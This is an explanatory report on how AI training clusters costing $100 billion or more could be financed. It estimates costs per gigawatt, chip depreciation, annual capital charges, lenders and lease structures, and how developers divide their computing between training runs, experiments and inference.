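# Financing AI training clusters that cost $100 billion or more

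## What a $100-billion training cluster is and who would pay for it

A training cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can all work on one computation, together with the buildings that house them and the power supply that runs them. That computation, called a training run, usually lasts months. The chips repeatedly adjust the numbers that make up an AI model, and the run produces one finished model. Companies use much the same chips for inference, which is the separate job of answering users' requests with that model.

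If recent trends hold, the largest training clusters of 2028 to 2030 will cost $100 billion or more each. A much smaller run gives a feel for the quantities. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, reports that Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days, with 27 megawatts (MW) of installed power. Researchers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single addition or multiplication, and the total is a product of four things:

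FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision Meta used. If the chips achieve 40% of that speed, a common assumption, 16,000 of them running for 6.2 million seconds perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure for the run. To make a run ten times larger, a developer needs some combination of more chips, faster chips, a higher percentage of their top speed, and a longer running time. Most of the growth so far has come from buying more chips.

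### Why developers want larger runs

Models trained with more compute have generally done better on tests. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, bases its forecasts on this pattern. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, scores have recently risen by about 14% with each tenfold increase in training compute. But training compute accounts for a little under half of the variation in GPQA scores between models, and differences in data and training methods could explain much of the rest.

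Better algorithms could reduce the need for more chips, which Epoch AI counts as a key uncertainty. But it argues that the algorithms that mattered most were the ones that let developers use more computing, and that finding new ones seems to take computing too. Epoch AI's dashboard, *Trends in AI*, shows the best score on the institute's index of AI capabilities rising 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer). Models without that training have gained 6 points a year, so the new method roughly doubled the pace. But reasoning training also improves with more computing, and developers kept buying chips. For a lender, a new method is probably more likely to change what a cluster is used for than to leave it idle, although nobody can guarantee that the next one will follow this pattern.

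### The size expected by 2030

Epoch AI's projection extends two growth rates to 2030. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, and the cost of the hardware in the leading clusters has grown by a factor of 1.9 a year. If both trends continue, the largest runs in 2030 will use about 10^29 FLOP, which works out to some 2,500 times the Llama run, and the leading clusters will cost about $200 billion. Epoch AI's own summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, gives a more cautious cost of "over $100B", and the range of $100 billion to $200 billion combines the two figures.

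The cost trend comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on some 500 machines and fitted a line through those that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Several of the researchers work at Epoch AI, so the two publications amount to one estimate. The projection starts from Colossus, the most expensive machine in operation in March 2025, which Elon Musk's company xAI built with about $7 billion of hardware. It reaches $25 billion in mid-2027, $50 billion in mid-2028, $100 billion in mid-2029 and $200 billion in mid-2030. These sums cover only chips, servers and network switches. For the 2030 machine, which would need 9 gigawatts (GW) of power, Pilz and colleagues add roughly $90 billion for the facility.

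Computing can grow more than twice as fast as cost partly because chips improve. The leading machines became 2.5 times as fast each year while their cost grew 1.9 times, which works out to about 1.3 times as much speed per dollar. Developers also moved to less precise number formats that chips process faster, and they made training runs 1.4 times as long each year. Growth from longer runs is running out. At the same rate, a run in 2030 would last 16 months, and a model that takes so long to train risks losing to a rival that started later with better methods. Epoch AI notes reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. If they stay there, Pilz and colleagues point out, clusters will have to grow faster than they have so far to keep training compute on its trend. Their cost will presumably grow faster too.

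Even if the trend continues, the 2030 cost is highly uncertain. Pilz and colleagues estimate with 90% confidence that costs grow by a factor of between 1.8 and 2.1 each year. Compounded over five years, that difference alone gives a 2030 range of about $150 billion to about $345 billion. Their cost estimate for any one machine may also be off by a factor of three.

Construction has since outpaced the trend. By late November 2026, the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1,246 MW of power for its servers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $30 billion as the typical cost of computing hardware per gigawatt of server power. At that rate, Colossus 2 would have about $37 billion of hardware, compared with about $20 billion on the trend for the same month (arithmetic). This comparison slightly overstates the site's lead, because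 several companies share the site and it may not work as a single training cluster.

All these figures are extrapolations, and Epoch AI's forecast holds "as long as investment keeps growing". It ranks investors' willingness to pay as a larger uncertainty than data, chips or electricity. Pilz and colleagues expect power to run short first, but they also think the trend ultimately depends on AI earning enough to justify the expense. Epoch AI expects the investment to continue because companies' spending plans already cover the clusters of 2028, and because AI developers' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, which would bring it to hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. The risks it lists are regulation, a recession, a war, and a stall in capabilities, after which companies would spend their money on serving existing models cheaply. The spending plans are the firmer of the two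 reasons, but they extend only to 2028, about when the first $100 billion clusters would appear. After that, the forecast depends on future revenue.

### The parties, and the path of one dollar

The laboratory that trains a model often does not own the cluster. The owner may be a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud and data-centre companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and sometimes Oracle). It may also be a neocloud, a younger company such as CoreWeave that borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out. Of the five largest sites in Epoch AI's records, only Meta's has a single company as both owner and user.

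| Site | Owner | Users | Server power, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW |

The owners of a cluster get their money from lenders and shareholders. Lenders (banks, insurers, bond buyers and private-credit funds) want their capital back with a fixed return, and they gain nothing extra if the model succeeds. Shareholders take the first losses and keep whatever is left after the lenders are paid. Sovereign funds, which are investment funds owned by states, can lend or buy shares. Governments could in principle build the machines themselves, but they have mostly stopped doing so. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI computing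 in their data rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and that the most expensive government machines cost about $600 million each, under a tenth of the cost of Colossus. A government is more likely to be involved as a guarantor, a lender or a tax authority.

A hyperscaler can pay for a cluster out of its own earnings. Meta, for example, can buy chips with the money it earns from advertisers, in which case its shareholders forgo a dividend they might have received.

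The longer path involves borrowing, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A fund managed by the investment firm Apollo lends money to AI XPV Platform, a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), which is a company that exists only to own this one set of equipment and carry the debt against it. The SPV buys racks of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic pays the rent from Claude revenue or, if that falls short, from its shareholders' money. The SPV uses the rent to pay the fund interest and repay the loan.

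Lenders committed $34.5 billion to this vehicle. They also have a backstop for $30 billion of it, which is a promise by a stronger party to pay if the borrower or tenant cannot. Broadcom, a chip company that profits when more TPU systems go into service, provides the backstop. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it must cover most of what the lenders are still owed.

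Five projects have borrowed another $15.2 billion to build data centres for the racks. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the data centres and pass them on to Anthropic, and Google is guaranteeing part of Fluidstack's rent. Repayment of the building loans therefore depends on two tenants and a guarantor, while the chip loans depend on one tenant and one guarantor.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing, and points out that Anthropic announced the build-out when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. This is strong evidence that lenders will lend against future income, but weaker evidence that they would finance a $100 billion cluster. The two sets of loans total about half that sum, and most of the chip debt depends on the credit of Broadcom, which can back only a limited amount of such debt.

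### The terms of the trade

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, not on running costs such as electricity. Some published capex totals include finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases, and others leave them out.

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it invests, and free cash flow is what remains after cash capex. A company with $50 billion of operating cash flow and $40 billion of cash capex has $10 billion of free cash flow. Free cash flow turns negative when cash capex exceeds operating cash flow. As of June 2026, the combined cash capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

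Debt is investment grade if a rating agency rates it BBB- (Baa3 on Moody's scale) or higher. Many insurers and funds limit themselves to investment-grade debt, so they can buy a bond rated BBB but not one rated BB, whatever its yield.

The spread is the extra yield a borrower pays above a safe benchmark, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The safest part of the debt on Anthropic's chips pays 100 basis points, or one percentage point, more than US Treasury bonds. On $10 billion of debt, that would add $100 million a year in interest.

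A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's passed $47 billion in May 2026, or about $3.9 billion a month. It had been near $9 billion at the end of 2025, so Anthropic's actual revenue over the twelve months to May 2026 would be much lower than $47 billion. Young AI companies mostly publish run rates, so lenders have to check whether a figure is a run rate or actual revenue over a full year.

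### The model cluster

To compare sources of money, this report uses a hypothetical cluster that costs $100 billion, with $65 billion spent on servers and networking and $35 billion on buildings and power. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware, which is nearly the same split. At that price, the hypothetical cluster would have about 2.3 GW of server power (arithmetic). It is smaller than the clusters in the 2030 projection because its $100 billion includes the buildings. Its $65 billion of hardware would make it the leading cluster in late 2028 if the trend reported by Pilz and colleagues continues (arithmetic).

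A data centre close to the scale of a $100-billion training cluster is already under construction. Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater site would cost upwards of $100 billion, and *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, also from Epoch AI, projects that Fairwater Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW of server power in the second quarter of 2028. The institute adds that a whole data centre does not necessarily serve a single training run. Worldwide AI capital spending is already far larger than $100 billion, approaching $1 trillion a year by Epoch AI's estimate. The difficulty is putting a tenth of that into one cluster, on the credit of a handful of companies, and recovering the money before the chips are obsolete.

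Anyone judging whether the model cluster can find its money has these questions to answer, in this order:

1. What does it cost to build, and how much must it earn each year to repay that cost with a return?
2. How much of a developer's computing goes to one training run, and how much is left to earn money from customers?
3. How much could the largest technology companies pay from their own cash flow?
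4. How much more could they borrow on their own credit, and at what spread?
5. What will lenders advance against the data centre, the chips or the lease alone?
6. Who signs the long contracts for computing that stand behind those loans, and can they pay?
7. How much equity can an independent laboratory raise?
8. What could the Gulf's sovereign funds add, and on what terms?
9. Would a government guarantee the debt, lend the money or forgo tax?
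10. How much revenue does the spending need, and how does that compare with what AI companies earn?
11. If present revenue falls short, is the prospect of trillions of dollars a year in economic value a good enough reason to build anyway?
12. Who bears the loss if investors withdraw when the cluster is half built?

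## Working out what the cluster costs, up front and per year

Builders price data centres by the gigawatt because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. The model cluster's size in gigawatts is therefore $100 billion divided by the price per gigawatt. Current estimates range from $30 billion to $80 billion per gigawatt, partly because people mean different things by a gigawatt.

### What a gigawatt costs

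IT power (the "server power" of the previous section) is what the servers and network equipment can draw. Facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. At a PUE of 1.2, a site with 1 GW of facility power has only 833 MW of IT power, so the same site costs less per gigawatt of facility power than per gigawatt of IT power.

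The December 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, down from the $44 billion Epoch published in 2025. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of that, and the facility, land and utility works account for $12 billion. The cost is typically about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a campus with 200 MW of facility power at $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the data centre, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for IT equipment. That is $41 billion per gigawatt of facility power. The campus can run only about 167 MW of servers, and dividing the $8.2 billion by that capacity gives $49 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the figure to compare with Epoch AI's $38 billion.

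Bloomberg's estimate is lower, at about $30 billion for a 1 GW site near Abilene, Texas. That includes $17.1 billion for chips and servers, $3 billion for electrical systems, $1.66 billion for cooling and $2.79 billion reserved for overruns, according to Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026). The highest figures come from people who sell the equipment. Young Liu, chairman of the server manufacturer Foxconn, says that a 1 GW data centre built around Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI systems, would cost up to $47 billion, according to Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the cost at $60 billion to $80 billion, according to The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality*.

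| Estimate | Cost per GW | Kind of GW | Computing hardware | Everything else | $100 billion buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, in Exame | $30B | not stated | $17.1B | $12.9B | 3.3 GW |
| Epoch AI | $38B | IT power | $26B | $12B | 2.6 GW |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | $41B | facility power | $28B | $13B | 2.4 GW |
| Foxconn, in Mujtaba | $47B | not stated | $32.4B | $14.6B | 2.1 GW |
| Huang, in The Daily Star | $60–80B | not stated | not stated | not stated | 1.3–1.7 GW |

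(The last column is arithmetic, as is the split of the Foxconn figure, which multiplies 3,557 racks by $9.1 million each. A rack is a cabinet of servers.)

The estimates differ mostly on the cost of computing hardware. For everything else they are fairly close, at $12 billion to $15 billion. Epoch AI uses one hardware cost per watt for every type of chip, on the grounds that this cost has barely changed from one generation to the next. Foxconn's figures cast some doubt on that assumption. Van Nieuwerburgh prices a rack of Nvidia's previous generation at about $4 million, less than half the price of a Vera Rubin rack. Because a Vera Rubin rack also uses far more power, the price per watt has risen less, by somewhere between 15% and 40%, depending on which kind of gigawatt Liu meant (arithmetic). Costs also depend on the prices a buyer can negotiate and on local labour costs and tax breaks.

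$100 billion buys between 2.0 and 2.6 GW of IT power, based on the two estimates that specify the kind of gigawatt. The 2.3 GW given earlier for the model cluster is in the middle of that range, so it needs no change. If Huang is right, the cluster would be little more than half that size, but the cost and the amount to finance would still be $100 billion.

The model cluster's 65/35 split matches Alphabet's spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes the company as saying that about 65% of its technical infrastructure investment in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking and 35% on data centres. Those percentages cover everything Alphabet was building that quarter, but Epoch AI and Van Nieuwerburgh both put the share for servers and networking at about 68% for a single site.

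Finer breakdowns are scarce, and the best available are second-hand reports of estimates by the research firm Bernstein. The blog Techflie (2025) reports Bernstein's estimate that networking takes 13% of the total, which would be $13 billion of the model cluster and would leave $52 billion for the servers. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, Bernstein puts generators and turbines at about 6%, transformers at 5%, backup power units at 4% and cooling at 4%. These would cost $19 billion in total, leaving $16 billion for the building, the land, the grid connection and other electrical work.

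### Two sites as checks

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at $32 billion. Dividing that by the site's 824 MW of IT power gives $39 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI calculates the cost of every site from a standard rate, so this estimate does little to confirm that rate. Bloomberg's scenario for the same area is a better test because it draws on the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield and Bloomberg's own analysts. Its $30 billion figure agrees with Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt of facility power, if Bloomberg also meant facility power. Bloomberg's figure is still a scenario, and nobody has published the actual cost.

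Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana is a real transaction, which an earlier draft by Van Nieuwerburgh describes as about 2 GW of capacity for a total investment of around $30 billion, or $15 billion per gigawatt. That is half the lowest estimate for a fully equipped site, so it presumably leaves out the chips. It fits well as a price for buildings and power. Cushman & Wakefield's average for new sites in the United States and Canada is $17.6 billion per gigawatt without chips, and the estimates in the table are slightly lower. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also spoke of roughly "15 billion a gigawatt" in October 2026. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, takes that figure to include servers, which is hard to reconcile with any of the estimates above.

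Hyperion therefore supports the estimate of $35 billion, or $15 billion per gigawatt, for the model cluster's buildings and power. It also shows that an announced price can mislead, because the $30 billion figure leaves out roughly two-thirds of Hyperion's full cost.

### How long the chips last

Companies spread the cost of a server over its useful life, which is the number of years they expect to use it, and charge each year's share against profit as depreciation. Alphabet uses six years for servers and networking equipment and seven to 40 years for data centres.

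Management chooses how many years to depreciate equipment over, and companies with similar equipment have chosen differently. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) compares the annual reports. Microsoft gives a range of two to six years, and CoreWeave uses six. Amazon and Meta both changed their estimates on 1 January 2025, with no cash changing hands. Amazon cut the life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was developing faster, which added $1.4 billion to that year's depreciation. Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which reduced its depreciation by $2.9 billion.

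Critics think even five years is too long. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). Brightman argues that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years (Fortune, 2026). He counts a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its yearly depreciation and a return on the capital. That is a sensible test of whether the chip was a good purchase, but it is too strict for predicting how long the chip will run. The purchase price is already spent, so an owner with no better use for the space will keep running a chip as long as it earns more than its running costs.

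Resale prices partly support the critics. According to the National Law Review, used H100 systems have sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. *AI Chip Lifespans*, on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, adds that a buyer of used chips needs power, cooling and skilled staff, so most potential buyers are the same companies that would be selling.

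The case for six years is that old chips move to easier work. SiliconANGLE describes a chip that trains models for two years, answers users' requests for the next two, and runs non-urgent jobs for the last two. Recent prices fit this account. Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that an H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, was worth more than a year earlier because computing was still scarce. Digital Citizen reports that rents for the A100, which came out in 2020, have also been rising.

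I would not put much weight on prices set during a shortage, and Meta's reported profits benefit from assuming a long chip life. Rajgopal thinks a chip can keep working long after newer ones have made it a poor way to buy computing, so old chips still in service do not prove that the accounts are right. How long old chips stay in use depends largely on what is scarce. If developers cannot get enough new chips, they keep using the old ones. If they can get the chips but not the power, each old chip uses electricity that would produce more computing in a newer one, so the owner has a reason to remove it even though it still works.

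Six years is therefore a defensible starting point for the model cluster's life, but a cautious lender would also want to see the costs calculated over four. Foxconn's Liu put yearly hardware depreciation at $7.8 billion, six times the $1.3 billion electricity bill. If he meant the racks alone, dividing their cost by that figure gives a life of a little over four years.

### The annual capital charge

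Depreciation leaves out the return that lenders and shareholders expect on their money. The annual capital charge includes it. This is the level yearly sum that repays an asset's cost, with a return, over the asset's life:

annual capital charge = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly return and n is the life in years. The formula works like the one for a fixed-rate mortgage. A payment due in t years is worth its amount divided by (1 + r)^t today. The formula gives the equal yearly payment that makes all n payments together worth the original cost today.

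The model cluster's $65 billion of servers and networking carries a charge of $13.6 billion a year, assuming a 7% return and a six-year life. In the first year, $4.6 billion of that is return and $9.1 billion repays capital. By the sixth year, the return has shrunk to $0.9 billion and the rest repays capital. The $35 billion of buildings and power adds $3.3 billion a year, at the same 7% return over 20 years. The total is $16.9 billion a year, compared with $12.6 billion of depreciation in the accounts.

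| Life of servers and networking | Yearly charge at 7% | Yearly charge at 11% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $16.9B | $19.8B |
| 4 years | $22.5B | $25.3B |
| 3 years | $28.1B | $31.0B |

(All arithmetic, with buildings and power over 20 years.)

The 7% return assumes a strong owner, and the 11% return a riskier one. Raising the return from 7% to 11% adds $2.8 billion to the annual cost, while cutting the chips' life from six years to four adds $5.6 billion at 7%. So a lender should worry at least as much about how long the chips will bring in revenue as about the interest rate. The buildings' life matters much less, since extending it from 20 years to 30 would save only about $0.5 billion a year.

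Epoch AI's similar calculation for a typical 1 GW site multiplies the cost of servers by 0.24 and the cost of the facility by 0.13 to get a yearly charge. Applying those factors to the model cluster gives $20.2 billion a year, close to the 11% case. Epoch AI estimates that the 1 GW site costs about $8.5 billion a year, including operating costs. That rises to about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

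Electricity and staff add to the capital charge. Epoch AI assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and that servers draw 71% of their maximum power on average. On those assumptions, electricity for the model cluster would cost about $1.4 billion a year. At Foxconn's figure of $1.3 billion per gigawatt, it would cost about $3 billion, which is still less than a fifth of the capital charge. Both totals are this report's calculations.

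The formula makes the cluster look easier to pay for than it is, partly because it starts counting when the cluster opens, although the owner has to pay for the buildings earlier. Epoch AI found that sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power. If the owner spends the $35 billion evenly over the two years before opening, a 7% annual return on that money adds about $2.5 billion.

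The formula also assumes level payments, but a chip's rent usually falls as better chips arrive. Suppose the servers earn 20% less each year. To repay their cost over six years at 7%, they would need to earn $21.3 billion after running costs in the first year, instead of $13.6 billion (arithmetic). The owner would then need customers who will pay high prices from the start, or a contract that fixes the rent.

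### A $100 billion run or a $5 billion run

The cost of a training run can mean the price of the whole cluster or the amortised cost, which is the part of the cluster's cost that belongs to that run. If a run occupies the whole model cluster for 100 days, its share of the year's capital charge at 7% is 100/365 of $16.9 billion, or $4.6 billion. Electricity for those days adds $0.4 billion to $0.8 billion, so the run costs roughly $5 billion. If the chips last four years, the run's capital charge alone would be $6.2 billion. Epoch AI makes the same distinction in its projection for 2030, which puts the hardware at hundreds of billions of dollars and each model at billions.

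The $5 billion price is right only if the cluster is put to worthwhile use the rest of the time. In the year of the run, work done on the other 265 days has to cover $12.3 billion of capital charges, and the servers then have five more years of charges to be covered. If the owner had no use for the cluster after the run, the run would have cost $100 billion, less whatever the equipment and buildings sold for. A developer that rents the cluster for 100 days can budget for $5 billion, but somebody still has to put up the full $100 billion first.

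## Deciding how much of a developer's computing goes to one training run

A company's capital expenditure is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run, because most of the chips it buys are used for other work. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Alphabet owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, more than any other company. But about half of that went to its cloud business, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, shared the rest with recommendation systems and other internal uses. OpenAI owned very few chips, yet it had about as much computing available as DeepMind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated speed) and DeepMind 1.58 million. The error ranges are wide enough that either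 could have been ahead.

Suppose a developer can use $500 billion worth of chips and buildings. Giving a fifth of them to one training run requires a $100 billion cluster, the size of the model cluster, while giving a fiftieth requires only a $10 billion one.

### Experiments, final runs and users

Developers use computing for experiments, final training runs and inference. Experiments include running small trials, generating training data and training models that are never released. The final run produces the model that customers use.

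Few developers publish how they divide their computing, and the most detailed estimate covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI used figures that OpenAI had shown to investors and journalists had reported: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two years and counted $2 billion for research. It then combined research and training into $5 billion of research and development (R&D), because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two.

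It then estimated the cost of the final runs separately. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of those ranges gives about $390 million. Including the final runs of OpenAI's other models, the total was about $500 million.

| OpenAI's use of computing, 2024 | Spending | Share |
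|---|---|---|
| Experiments and other research | $4.5B | 66% |
| Final training runs | $0.5B | 7% |
| Inference | $1.8B | 26% |

(The first row and the shares are arithmetic.)

The investor documents were from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. The inference figure also presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D computing costs when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those costs with its own estimates of what the companies' final runs cost. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D computing spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%. Three companies are a small sample,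 and MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than $220 million on R&D computing, so they may be a poor guide to a developer with a $100 billion cluster. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

The share that goes to inference varies more. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* put it at 60% to 80% for large developers, based on companies' reported spending and energy use. That range looks too high for the independent laboratories. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's computing expenses that year went to research and training. The range is more plausible for a company such as Meta, which runs smaller models for a very large number of users.

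Demand from users has since grown quickly. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. This gives developers a reason to devote a larger share of their chips to users, but there is no published figure for how they divided their chips in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which is running AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference presumably comes from newer equipment that handles this work more efficiently, so it does not show that developers moved chips away from training.

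A training run's share of the developer's chips while it lasts matters more for cluster size than its share of a year's spending. GPT-4.5 accounted for about 6% of OpenAI's computing costs in 2024. It probably trained from May to September, when OpenAI could use roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents, so a cluster of about 63,000 would have been nearly a third of the total. This share is rough, and it would be smaller if the fleet were estimated from OpenAI's 2024 cloud bill, which implies more chips than its power capacity does.

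### Why training and inference budgets stay similar

Theory also gives a reason to expect that neither training nor inference will take nearly all of a developer's compute. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, a 2024 Epoch AI essay by Erdil, starts from the apparent coincidence that training a model took about as much compute as a year of inference. OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers trained models on about 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference, so training a model took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens.

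Erdil's explanation is that a developer can substitute training for inference, and the reverse. It can train a small model on more data than usual, which takes more computing at first but less for each answer. Or it can use less computing for training and have the model work longer on each answer, or write several answers and pick the best. As a rule of thumb, ten times as much training computing lets a developer use a tenth of the inference computing for the same quality.

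Suppose a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 operations) for training and 100 for inference. If it increases training tenfold, it can cut inference to a tenth without users noticing a difference. It then uses 10 zettaFLOP for each, and the total falls from 101 to 20.

The rate of exchange does not have to be one for one. If multiplying training by 10^β allows a developer to divide inference by 10^α, the cheapest split gives training this share of the total:

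training share = α / (α + β)

Suppose that a tenfold increase in training compute cuts the inference compute needed for the same performance a hundredfold, so that α is 2 and β is 1. A developer that splits 300 zettaFLOP equally between training and inference wastes some of it, because it could get the same performance with 189 for training and 95 for inference, a total of about 283. The best split of the 300 is two-thirds for training, or 200, and 100 for inference. From that split, raising training and cutting inference by the same proportions would increase the total to about 315.

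For one budget to be ten times the other, α would have to be ten times β or a tenth of it. None of the techniques that Erdil lists has a ratio close to that. The most lopsided is generating many answers and checking them with little compute, where a millionfold increase in inference compute can replace up to a thousandfold increase in training compute. That is six orders of magnitude for three, a ratio of two to one.

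The argument fails when a developer can no longer reduce inference costs by spending more on training. Each technique for doing this works over a limited range, often about a factor of ten, although developers can combine several. Once a developer has used them all, it can't offset the inference cost of new users with more training. Epoch AI found in an earlier study that inference over a model's lifetime often costs far more than its training. The argument also depends on the developer knowing before training how many users it will have, and paying for both training and inference. A company that publishes a model for others to run pays only for the training.

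Developers could also shift more of their computing to research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a scenario in which AI systems carry out much of a leading company's research in 2027. Experiments take 35% of the company's computing and outside customers only about 20%. The scenario is not evidence, but a company like that would have far less computing serving paying customers.

OpenAI's figures are loosely consistent with the argument. In 2024 it spent nearly three times as much on R&D as on inference, and in 2025 it spent about the same on each. Erdil predicts only that the two will stay within a factor of ten, so this is a weak test. The prediction still matters to a lender, because a developer that wants $100 billion of computing for training will probably want a comparable amount for its users, and both will need financing unless one cluster can do both jobs at different times.

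### How far one run's share can rise

In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a frontier training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed compute while it is under way. The size of the largest AI data centre supports this estimate. According to Epoch AI, it had 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, which by our calculation was about 3% of the compute probably operating worldwide.

That share has to rise if training compute grows faster than installed compute. Epoch AI's report has training compute growing 4 to 5 times a year and installed compute 2.3 times. Taking 4.5 for training:

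share after t years = 2.5% × (4.5 / 2.3)^t

The share of the world's AI chips that one training run would need nearly doubles every year, from 4.9% after one year to 9.6% after two and 18.7% after three. It reaches 20% in late 2028 and 100% in early 2031.

Newer growth rates change the dates only a little. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence range of 4 to 6. Installed compute has grown by more than a factor of 2.3 a year. It roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's November 2026 figure is a factor of 2.6 a year.

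| Training compute, growth per year | Installed compute, growth per year | Share multiplies each year by | Years to 20% | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5× | 2.3× | 1.96 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| 5× | 2.6× | 1.92 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 5× | 3× | 1.67 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| 4× | 2.6× | 1.54 | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| 6× | 2.6× | 2.31 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

(All arithmetic, starting from 2.5% in September 2025.)

One training run would reach 20% of world computing capacity between early 2028 and mid-2030, the same period in which the first $100 billion clusters should appear. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in new capacity is slowing, but they are not statistically significant. If that growth slows while training compute keeps growing at the same pace, one run's share will rise faster, making the earlier dates more likely.

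The calculation assumes that runs stay the same length, and they do seem to have stopped getting longer. If they grew 1.4 times longer each year, as they used to, the share in the first row would grow only 1.4-fold a year and take about six years to reach 20%.

A training run that uses 20% of the world's operating AI computing may take all the computing that one developer has. OpenAI had access to only 10% to 15% of the world's total at the end of 2025. To train on 20%, it would have to increase its share and then stop serving users during the run.

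Developers have been devoting a larger share of their computing to a single training run. OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, nearly as fast as training compute. At those rates, a run's share of OpenAI's computing would grow by only about an eighth each year. An earlier Epoch AI essay put the growth of OpenAI's computing at 2.2-fold a year, and concluded that training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for only another one or two years by taking a larger share of that computing. Because the total has grown faster than the essay assumed, OpenAI can probably keep raising the share for longer.

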